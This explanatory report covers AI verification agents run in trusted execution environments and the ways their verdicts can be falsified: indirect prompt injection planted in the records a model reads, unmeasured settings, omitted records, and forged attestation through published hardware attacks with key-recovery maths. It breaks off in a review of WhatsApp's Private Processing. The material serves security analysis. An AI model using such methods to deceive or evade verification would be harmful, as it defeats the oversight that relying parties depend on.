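# Tampering with AI verification agents: forged hardware attestation and falsified data

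## What a verification agent does and what attestation proves

A verification agent is a program, usually built on an AI model, that examines confidential records for someone who is not allowed to see them and reports only the answer to a question agreed in advance. This answer, called the verdict, is often yes or no. The inspected party is the company or state whose records the agent examines. The relying party is the auditor, regulator or foreign government that acts on the verdict. Technical papers usually call these parties the prover and the verifier. The arrangement is useful when there are good reasons both for the inspected party to keep its records secret and for the relying party not to take its word.

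Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a set amount of computation, and a laboratory bound by it keeps a workload record of each job its chips carry out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a record that would give the time, the server, the model that ran, and hashes of the input and output data in place of the raw data. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any character of the file changes.) The laboratory will not hand these records over to a rival state, because they would show a competitor a good deal about what it is building, but the rival state has little reason to trust the laboratory's bare assurance. The laboratory instead submits one million of the records to an agent, which reports yes if any of the jobs was prohibited training and no if none was.

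### Why inspectors and proofs are not enough

Arms control has traditionally relied on human inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). This worked because missiles are large and had to leave through the gate. A training run produces no such shipment, and the best evidence of it is in records that the laboratory wants to protect. An inspector who reads those records will remember them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes this the main argument for using code instead of human inspectors, because programmers can write a program that retains and transmits nothing beyond what the job requires, and both sides can inspect it down to the byte. Human review would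 also be slow, since reading a million records at one minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours.

The relying party also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon may contain that information, and an inspected party that has seen the test in advance can prepare a model to pass it, as Harack notes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a protected program could reassure both parties. The inspected party would know that nobody will steal its models, data or code. The relying party would know that its tests will run faithfully and that the inspected party will not study them to rig the result.

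Cryptography already has tools for parties who distrust each other. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a mathematical statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In multi-party computation, several parties jointly compute a result from inputs that each keeps hidden. Both rest largely on mathematics, so in principle they are stronger than anything that depends on a chip. But they take a lot of computation. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), even optimised systems for proving that a neural network ran correctly scale only to small or medium networks like GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

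Such proofs also need a question that can be stated mathematically. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, gives the example of proving that a body of code "contains no hardcoded secrets", which instead takes reading and judgement. Checking for prohibited training raises both kinds of question. A proof would work well for checking whether the computation in a record exceeds a threshold, since that is arithmetic, but deciding whether ten jobs labelled as separate experiments were in substance one training run is closer to Rowstron's example.

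In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose letting a model do the judging. They start from the standard problem in cryptography, in which parties holding private data x₁, …, xₙ want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) correctly without learning anything about each other's data. If everyone trusted some third party, each could hand over its data and that party could compute the answer. Cryptography exists largely because no such party is available. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable model can fill this role inside what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment, where the parties agree on the model, the prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The model reads the code and the database, and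 can output only YES or NO. For the laboratory, x is the set of one million records, F is the question of whether any was prohibited training, and y is YES or NO.

The environment must meet three conditions. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one inspection to the next. The flow of information in and out must be fixed in advance, and users must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in place. The model must also be trustworthy and able to do the task. Secrecy depends largely on restricting the outputs. Rowstron bounds what a session can leak by the number of questions multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, so one yes-or-no question reveals at most one bit. A relying party with unlimited questions could piece the records together bit by bit, so designers limit the number of questions.

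The parties give up proof, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. Their guarantees are heuristic and therefore weaker than those of cryptography, partly because nobody can map a question in ordinary language exactly onto a mathematical function. In a small test, they generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes and asked Gemini-1.5-Flash whether a proposed colouring kept neighbouring nodes in different colours. The model was right 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct (83%), but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. Gemini-1.5-Flash was a small model from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how a current model would do. A more durable finding is that the model succeeded more often at writing code to check the colouring. An agent that inspects workload records should likewise leave calculations to ordinary code and use the model for the parts that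 need reading.

The second of the three conditions is difficult to meet in practice because the relying party has to verify which model and prompt are running on a computer that it does not control and may never see. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that a zero-knowledge proof that a program is safe gives no assurance that the remote machine is running that program.

### How remote attestation works

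On an ordinary computer, whoever administers the machine can read and change anything that runs on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's operator, chiefly by encrypting that memory with keys that the operating system cannot reach. Some TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, hold a whole virtual computer, called a confidential virtual machine. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software a TEE has loaded. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidential computing as requiring computation to take place in a TEE that is both hardware-based and attested.

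Before anything runs, the laboratory and the relying party agree on the agent's code, model and prompt, the definition of prohibited training, and the two answers the agent may give. Both read the source code. In the *Double Blind Evals* (2026) scheme, every layer of the software builds deterministically from public source, so anyone can build a bit-for-bit identical copy and know in advance what fingerprint the hardware should report.

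The laboratory then loads the agent into a TEE, on its own machines or a cloud provider's. As the software loads, the hardware records a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of that software. A virtual machine starts in stages, so the measurement has to cover a chain of programs. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's account of remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of permanent code in the chip that measures the bootloader, which measures the core of the operating system before starting it. A common method folds each stage into a running value. If M is the value so far and s is the next program, the new value is M′ = H(M ‖ H(s)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Different software, or the same software in a different order, gives a different final value, and no later stage can remove an earlier one from the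 running value.

The relying party now sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The nonce goes into a report together with the measurement, and the hardware signs the report. On a TDX machine, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the virtual machine requests the report from the processor, and a separate protected program on the same host confirms that the report originated there and signs it. The signed report is called the quote, and the secret key that signs it is the attestation key, which the hardware maker certifies. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many uses the device's owner must not be able to extract this key, since anyone who has it can fabricate evidence.

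When the quote arrives, the relying party makes three checks, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain: the maker has signed a certificate for the attestation key, and the relying party follows the signatures upwards until it reaches the maker's root key, which it already holds. The measurement must equal the expected value. And the nonce must be the one that the relying party sent, which stops the laboratory from replaying a quote that it obtained on an earlier, more innocent occasion. Intel's guide adds a check on the versions of the firmware, because a genuine chip may be running firmware with a known flaw. That firmware belongs to the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.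 (Readers of *RFC 9334* should know that its "verifier" is whoever appraises the quote, and that it keeps "relying party" for whoever acts on the result. In the laboratory's case one party does both.)

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a matching nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the nonce was created. The values in the report may be much older. For example, a report signed this morning can contain a measurement taken when the machine started, so it may not reflect later changes to the running software.

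The records should enter the machine only at this point. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains that the report can carry a session key, which lets whoever has checked the quote open an encrypted channel to the attested program. Without that link between the report and the channel, the laboratory might verify one machine and send its data to another. The laboratory has at least as much reason to check as the relying party does, since its secrets are at stake. In *Double Blind Evals*, each participant therefore does the verification itself, and the data moves only if every measurement matches.

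The agent reads the million records, reaches its verdict and signs it. In Rowstron's prototype, one of several built so far, the program generates the signing key pair inside the TEE at start-up, and the quote includes the public key. Anyone can then trace the signature on the verdict to that key, the key to the quote, and the quote to the hardware maker.

If the hardware and the keys are sound, the relying party now knows that a genuine TEE loaded a particular program and that this program signed the answer. It does not yet know whether the program is good at recognising prohibited training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* stresses that attestation ties an execution to a specific piece of code without showing that the code has any particular merit, so somebody still has to read and test it. Attestation also does not show that the program's inputs were true, because the measurement does not cover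 the records. If the laboratory gives a sound agent false records, the verdict will be wrong even though the quote is genuine, the measurement matches and the signature verifies.

### Where the verdict can become false

Suppose the relying party has received a "no", but the laboratory did carry out a prohibited run. The process could have gone wrong at any of six points between the run and the answer, and these are easiest to find by working backwards.

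Someone may have changed the verdict after the agent released it. This requires no access to the TEE, only control of a network, a database or the web page where an official reads the result. The signature reveals the change if the relying party itself checks the signature and the signature covers enough. A signed "no" alone could be last year's answer, or the answer to a narrower question. Rowstron has the agent sign the question together with the inspected party's signature over the verdict and a hash of the session, so that neither side can later attach the answer to something else. Of the six places, this is the easiest to secure.

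Alternatively, the verdict is exactly what the agent produced, but the model was misled. The laboratory writes the records that the model has to read, or the software that generates them, so a record can contain text that works as an instruction to the model. This technique is known as indirect prompt injection. It needs no special equipment, and it leaves the measurement untouched because the program has not changed. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text away from the model without harming the audit, and relies instead on a signed log of everything the agent read. The log would not correct the verdict at the time, but it would let an investigator prove the trick later if the inspected party ever opened its records.

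The need for attestation can make the agent easier to deceive. Shumailov and colleagues observe that running the model in a TEE in practice restricts the parties to open models and open-source infrastructure, because full attestation is otherwise impractical or impossible. They also observe that an adversary can use an open model to construct deceptive inputs offline. A laboratory with its own copy of the agent could try ten thousand phrasings and submit the one that works.

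Unintentional errors can do the same damage, since the question covers every record at once. Suppose the model wrongly flags one harmless record in a million and its errors are independent. A laboratory that submits a million harmless records then has a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, of getting a false "yes". Designers will want to make the agent require stronger evidence before it flags a record, but this also makes it more likely to miss a disguised training run.

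The laboratory may also have altered the records it gives the agent, for example by entering a smaller amount of computation or the name of a permitted model, or it may have left some out. If its chips did one million and one jobs and the agent receives one million records, the agent can correctly answer "no" about every record it saw and still miss a violation in the omitted job. Gloria Z distinguishes these as problems of accuracy and completeness, and completeness looks the harder of the two. The operator of an attested machine can start a second virtual machine beside the first, and neither can see into the other, so a valid quote from one doesn't show what else the chip was doing. Small omissions can hide a lot of computation. Gloria Z calculates that in a data centre of 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of the capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations in about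 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The relying party is in effect asking for proof that something did not happen, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the lopsided burden of proof for negative claims among the field's main challenges.

No improvement to the TEE helps with altered or missing records, because the records are changed or left out before the data reaches the TEE. The remedy has to start where the data originates. For example, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on the network cables that capture traffic and give the relying party hashes of it, which the relying party can use to check the data the laboratory provides.

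The quote may be genuine and the measurement correct while the program's behaviour depends on something that was not measured. Gloria Z mentions feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments, and regards such gaps as perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. For example, an agent might read its definition of prohibited training from a settings file outside the measured software. An administrator could then raise the threshold tenfold without changing the hash, and the agent would truthfully report that no record exceeds the limit it was given. This requires little access, since whoever starts the machine usually chooses its settings. ANSSI also warns that the software inside a confidential virtual machine often combines layers from several suppliers, including the cloud provider, and that the attestation report may not cover all of them. The remedy is to measure everything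 that can change the verdict, but checking that nothing has been left out is laborious.

Last, the quote may be a forgery. Anyone who obtains an attestation key, or can get the manufacturer to certify a new one, can sign a report with any measurement and any nonce. All three checks then pass even though the agreed agent never ran. This is technically the most demanding route, but the inspected party is well placed to try it because the machines may be in its own building, and ANSSI notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. Gloria Z describes key extraction as "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state that wants to cheat on a treaty. Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on it against the United States or China. A laboratory with a working key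 could write the verdict itself, so it would not need to falsify its records, mislead the model or tamper with the settings.

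## Laboratory attacks on attestation hardware

To forge a quote, a laboratory has to break the processor's protections, either by stealing a key that the maker built into the chip or by getting the chip to sign a false measurement. Academic researchers have done both on commercial server hardware. One team forged reports on AMD machines in December 2024 with less than $10 of equipment, and another did so on up-to-date Intel machines in September 2026 with $159 of parts.

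Laboratory attacks on TEEs have produced three different results, though news reports often describe any of them as "breaking" confidential computing. In some experiments, researchers read secrets from a TEE's memory. In others, they altered what a program did after the TEE had loaded it. In the most serious ones, they obtained a valid quote for a program that the TEE had never loaded.

Attacks that only read from the agent do the least harm to its verdict. The laboratory already knows its own records, so it would gain only the relying party's secrets, such as the content of a confidential test. AMD's *TDXRay* describes one such technique, in which host software traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine touches. The host learns something about what the program is doing but can't change the answer with this technique.

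Altering execution is worse, because an agent can then give a false verdict with a genuine attestation quote. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), someone with administrative control of the server can shift the stack pointer inside a confidential virtual machine, which marks where a program keeps its working data and the place it should return to. This can redirect the program or corrupt its data. An attacked agent would load correctly and produce the right measurement, but could then skip the step that flags a violation. StackWarp needs no physical access. AMD rated it as medium severity and had released microcode updates for most of the affected chips in 2025.

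An attacker can forge an attestation if they can read the attestation key from memory or alter the recorded measurement there.

### Why one stolen key is enough

Let m be the contents of a quote, including the measurement, the nonce and the firmware versions. The hardware computes a signature σ = Sign(d, m) with a secret key d, and the relying party runs Verify(Q, m, σ) with the matching public key Q. The check succeeds for any m signed with d, regardless of where the signing took place or whether the program described in m ever ran. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the attestation key as derived from a secret held in the machine's root of trust, and the procedure depends on that secret staying there.

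A forged quote must also contain the right values, but the inspected party already knows the agreed measurement and receives the nonce with the request. If the key came from a fully patched machine, the firmware versions will look right too. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes quotes forged with a stolen key as indistinguishable from valid ones.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leaked key can be used to sign forged attestation data on any processor, not just the one it came from. A laboratory with ten thousand servers would therefore need to open only one of them. It could even use a spare bought second-hand, unless the relying party accepts quotes only from chips on an agreed list.

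Some forgers would not have to break the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. They might not be able to decrypt a TEE that was already running, but they wouldn't need to do so to produce a false verdict. This is awkward for a treaty between the United States and China, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

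Foreshadow, an attack that Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018, recovered attestation keys for SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, which protects a single program (an "enclave") instead of a whole virtual machine. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before checking that they are allowed. This left traces of protected data in the processor's cache, from which the researchers recovered the keys without physical access. Intel responded with microcode updates and new keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a later attack, the ÆPIC Leak, which used a microcode flaw that left old data in part of an internal register. Software alone could exploit the flaw to extract secrets and forge attestations. Both attacks relied on implementation mistakes. The memory attacks of 2025 are harder to deal with because they exploit a design choice.

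### TEE.fail on DDR5 servers

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers connected through an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

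The researchers tested the attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server chips, both with DDR5, the memory in today's servers. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6 as platforms the work extends to. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Controlling the operating system adds little difficulty for a laboratory, which administers its own machines.

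The processor encrypts what it sends to protected memory, but a recording of the traffic can still reveal information because the encryption is deterministic. If K is the secret key, a the memory address and p the data, the processor stores c = E(K, a, p), so the same data at the same address always gives the same c. Suppose an agent keeps a flag at one address, with 0 for "nothing found" and 1 for "violation found". An observer without K cannot decrypt the flag, but can see when it changes. Once the observer has seen the ciphertexts for 0 and for 1, they can read every later value. Mixing something new into the encryption of each write would prevent this. Chuang and colleagues call the design a step back from the earlier SGX on personal computers, and say Intel made the change to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

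A signing key leaks through the same weakness. In the signature scheme that Intel uses, ECDSA, each signature requires a fresh secret number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n.

Here h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and obtain the key:

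d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

Careful programmers write signing code that takes the same time for every value of the secret nonce k, so that timing doesn't reveal k. But the code still fetches precomputed values from memory, and which values it fetches depends on k. Chuang and colleagues recognised these values by their ciphertexts, and recovered k and then the signing key by observing a single signing operation.

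The researchers extracted their machine's Provisioning Certification Key, which is more powerful than an ordinary attestation key. Intel certifies a provisioning key for each machine, and that key certifies the attestation key that signs quotes. With it, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. Their machine had the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to platforms it regards as fully trusted. A relying party that followed the verification procedure exactly, including the firmware version check, would have accepted the forged reports.

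The result on AMD was narrower. Zen 5's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from seeing the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine, but someone recording the memory bus can still see it. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside such a machine. These were a program's keys, not attestation keys. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both makers, but Chuang and colleagues describe that result only for Intel. A program's key would still be valuable to a laboratory under inspection. For example, a laboratory that had the key Rowstron's agent uses to sign its verdicts could sign a false verdict that traces back to a genuine quote.

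The researchers then tried their forged quotes on services in use. BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that handles millions of dollars each month, relies on TDX to assure users that the people who assemble blocks can neither see nor exploit their transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also attacked Secret, a network for private smart contracts with a market value of $57 million, in which every validating node holds the same master key. Without forging anything, they read one node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key, which shows that protecting the attestation keys alone would not be enough.

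Their result on graphics processors matters most for a verification agent, because a capable AI model usually runs on these chips. NVIDIA's chips have their own confidential mode and attestation. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. Applications that relied on dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX, accepted it. Two of these, one for hosting programming notebooks and one a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran with no TEE protection. The weak point seems to be the link between the two chips. A relying party depends on the attested software on the main processor to confirm which graphics processor is in use, and a forged TDX quote removes that assurance. An attacker could then use the attestation from one genuine graphics processor for work running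 somewhere else.

Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Several of the affected services have begun checking where a server is located, which in effect means relying on the physical security of the building.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

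Two attacks on older DDR4 memory appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, by the same group, records traffic passively. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the traffic. Keysight estimates that the equipment costs between $50 and $1,000, with Battering RAM at the low end.

WireTap exploits the same deterministic encryption as TEE.fail. The researchers slowed the memory of an SGX server until second-hand equipment could keep up, and recovered the key that signs its quotes. SC Media reports that this took less than 45 minutes, and lists the blockchain networks Phala, Secret and Crust as exposed. As with TEE.fail, the machine had fully trusted status, according to SecurityWeek. The countermeasures the WireTap researchers suggest include encrypting the signature inside the quote, which would help because the calculation of d above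 needs s as well as k.

Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, so an attacker with legitimate access to one can reach the data the processor protects at the other. On Intel machines, this lets the attacker read an enclave's data and write new data into it (The Hacker News, 2025). On AMD machines, it lets the attacker plant a backdoor in a confidential virtual machine without raising suspicion. According to the WireTap researchers, their attack mainly concerns confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly concerns integrity (The Hacker News, 2025). The difference is smaller in practice, since Intel accepts that either method can be used against SGX attestation keys.

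A laboratory could use WireTap to extract the attestation key and then remove the interposer. A backdoor planted with Battering RAM, however, requires the interposer to be in the server running the agent, where an inspector might find it.

Battering RAM also defeats AMD's fix for an earlier physical attack, BadRAM. In that attack, from December 2024, researchers altered a small chip on the memory module so that it reported twice the module's real capacity. This created duplicate addresses much like Battering RAM's. In ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers say that equipment costing less than $10 let them fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine protected by AMD's technology. AMD issued firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM evades this check because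 its duplicates appear only once the machine is running.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Some forgeries require only software, and the makers promise to resist such attacks. In February 2025 Google disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how AMD processors authenticate microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD signs each microcode update, and the processor checks the signature before loading the update. The signature covers a hash of the update, but AMD had used an insecure hash function, so an attacker with administrative control could prepare a malicious update that the processor would accept as AMD's own.

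The attack that Shen and Qin (2026) call EntrySign exploits a flaw in firmware authentication. The flaw lets an attacker replace part of the trusted computing base without stealing a key or watching the memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, their paper, states that the attack completely subverts the trust that the rest of the system places in microcode. AMD has corrected the flaw with updates that carry a higher security version number, but these protect a relying party only if that party rejects quotes from machines with a lower number.

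Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, targets AMD servers as they start up. During startup, a secure processor inside the chip fills in a table recording who may use each page of memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that malicious motherboard firmware can divert the data on its way to the table. The table then offers no protection, although the machine reports that it started correctly. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports and to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the host can read its memory. AMD treats motherboard firmware as untrusted, so its design should have withstood the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100% and says the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5.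 AMD has listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well.

The attack that Shen and Qin themselves published in May 2026 leaves a more lasting problem. AMD had designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which can be written S₂₅₅. The chip applies a hash function repeatedly, so that

Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ),

and firmware with security version v receives a key derived from Sᵥ. Hashing is easy in one direction and infeasible in the other. Someone who breaks version 5 can therefore calculate the keys for versions 4 and below, but not for version 6. If AMD fixes the flaw in version 6, a relying party that insists on version 6 is safe again.

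All of this depends on keeping S₂₅₅ secret. Shen and Qin obtained it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, using only software. They first used a firmware flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the secure processor. They then worked out the stored seed's value by exploiting the fact that AMD had protected it against reading but not against writing, an attack they named BadFuse. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for every version and forge a valid report for any of them.

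AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on an earlier attack, which depends on a flaw already disclosed. AMD described the sequence accurately but didn't address the objection that the chain of hashes was meant to keep newer versions safe after someone had broken an older one, and on Milan it doesn't. A relying party can't solve the problem by demanding newer firmware, since a forger can sign for that version too. It would have to refuse quotes from Milan processors or find some other reason to trust them.

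AMD continues to publish smaller fixes. Its February set included one for a debug-interface flaw with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 (AMD 2026), and its May set included one for a missing lock that could let an administrator run code on the secure processor (AMD 2026). If an agreement permanently set the minimum firmware version at signing, that version would be out of date within months.

### DDRop and stale memory

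In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which extended active interference to DDR5 memory. DDR5 has a different command format from older memory, which makes the duplicate addresses used in Battering RAM impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead exploits a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor can confirm that memory holds properly encrypted data but not that the data is the latest version. The interposer discards selected writes, so the old contents remain and the processor later reads them as if they were new.

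An attack on Intel TDX gave researchers access to protected memory, including where the hardware stores a virtual machine's launch measurement. They started their own virtual machine, replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program, and requested an attestation report. Intel's trusted firmware returned a valid one. The researchers did not extract a key from the chip, so revoking stolen keys would not have stopped the attack.

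The result also weakens Intel's advice from a year earlier, when it responded to Battering RAM by recommending a cryptographic integrity mode, available on its newer processors, as additional protection against duplicate addresses. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode prevents an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine but not from forging the measurement of their own. A laboratory under inspection needs only to forge the measurement, so the relying party still could not be sure that the agent was genuine, although the mode would protect its secrets inside a genuine one.

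SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited and that no simple software patch is feasible. The $159 covers parts when building ten devices and excludes research and labour. However, the researchers have published the designs and firmware, so a later attacker could skip much of the research.

The table sets out the main attacks. "Host control" means administrative control of the server's software.

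| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Does an update cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel SGX | Software on the machine | None | Attestation keys | Yes, with new keys |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and host control | Under $10 | Forged reports, backdoors | Yes, but Battering RAM evades the fix |
| CVE-2024-56161 (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | None | Ability to load false microcode | Yes |
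| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical access and host control | About $50 | Reading and altering of protected memory | No |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical access and host control | Up to $1,000 | Attestation key | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access and host control | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning key and forged quotes; program keys on AMD | No |
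| StackWarp (2026) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Host control | None | Altered execution | Yes |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD Zen 5, with fixes also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Host control, including motherboard firmware | None | Forged reports, debug access | Yes |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Host control, including stored firmware | None | Root seed, forged reports for any version | No; AMD plans no action |
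| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Brief physical access and host control | $159 | Forged measurements on TDX | No |

### The makers' position on physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not dispute these findings, but they regard physical attacks as outside the protection they promise. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, and that it published this in 2021. It decided not to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

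Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for the business these chips were built for. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company wants protection against hackers, faulty software and curious administrators. The cloud company keeps outsiders away from the servers, and it would lose customers if its technicians were caught fitting interposers. Stronger memory encryption would make every customer pay for protection that most of them already get from the data center's physical security. The chip makers also published the limits of their security guarantees before the attacks appeared.

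But the argument assumes that whoever guards the server does not want to attack it. A laboratory under inspection may own the building, employ the technicians and buy the memory modules. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the ways an attacker might gain access to a cloud server: a corrupt insider, tampering during delivery, or legal compulsion. These are all difficult for an outsider, but such a laboratory can instruct its own staff to carry out the attack and can tamper with modules it has bought. It can also practise on an identical server for as long as it likes. Moving the agent to a commercial cloud would end the laboratory's physical control of the server, but under a treaty between states the inspected government may be able to compel the cloud company to give it access.

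Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, which often let anyone join from any location by presenting a valid quote. BuilderNet is a closer comparison for AI verification than a bank's rented server, because the operator possesses the machine and would profit from cheating. Intel itself advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but a relying party that has never visited the building has little basis for judging that protection.

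Vendors may still respond to attacks they consider out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a physical attack on its secure processor's firmware, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defence against something its threat model excludes. Customers with enough influence might obtain more fixes of this kind, but an update can't replace the memory encryption engine in the chips they already have.

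### Whether an attack would stay hidden

According to KU Leuven (2025), an attacker with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. But the researchers worked on their own servers, with no seals on the cases, no cameras and nobody trying to detect the attack. Their experiments show that the attacked machine's software gives no warning, but provide very little evidence about whether a guard or visiting inspector would notice an extra circuit board, an unexplained shutdown or a server that had moved.

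The equipment is becoming easier to conceal. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and forced the memory to run slowly, which De Meulemeester and colleagues say made the change easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. Modified memory modules could also arrive with the device already inside. An attack that takes minutes when the attacker is alone may still be impractical in a locked cage with an inspector present, but a guard would not be able to see the software attacks.

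Laboratory attacks do not show how often anyone forges quotes in practice. The lack of known cases is little reassurance, because a relying party that sees only the quote cannot recognise a good forgery and should expect to have caught none even if there had been a hundred. Many people could afford the attack, but its low price does not show how often it is used, because an AI laboratory that can change an unmeasured setting or leave out some of its records does not need an interposer.

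In a more direct test, one team would fit interposers in a few of several hundred guarded servers, and another would try to find them under the inspection rules of a proposed agreement. The relying party could then estimate the chance of detection, which is the figure that matters most to an inspected party deciding whether to cheat.

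## Security reviews of confidential AI services in use

WhatsApp can summarise a user's unread messages. It encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but phones are not powerful enough to run the model that writes the summaries. Meta therefore built Private Processing, a service that runs the model in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA graphics processors attached. A phone checks an attestation quote from Meta's machine before sending any messages.

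The phone is the relying party, and Meta is in much the same position as the laboratory, because it owns the machines and the design is supposed to keep it from interfering with them. Several of the worst flaws that reviewers found would have let Meta's staff run their own code behind a genuine attestation quote. Such code could change an answer as easily as it could copy a message, so these flaws matter to a treaty partner, who cares mainly about a correct verdict, as well as to a user, who cares about secrecy.

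### Two audits before launch

Meta hired Trail of Bits, a security company, to look for such flaws. Six consultants spent a combined twelve weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code, documentation and running machines. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) list 28 findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. The table shows how serious they judged the findings to be and how many Meta had fixed after two rounds of checks in April and May.

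| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | All findings |
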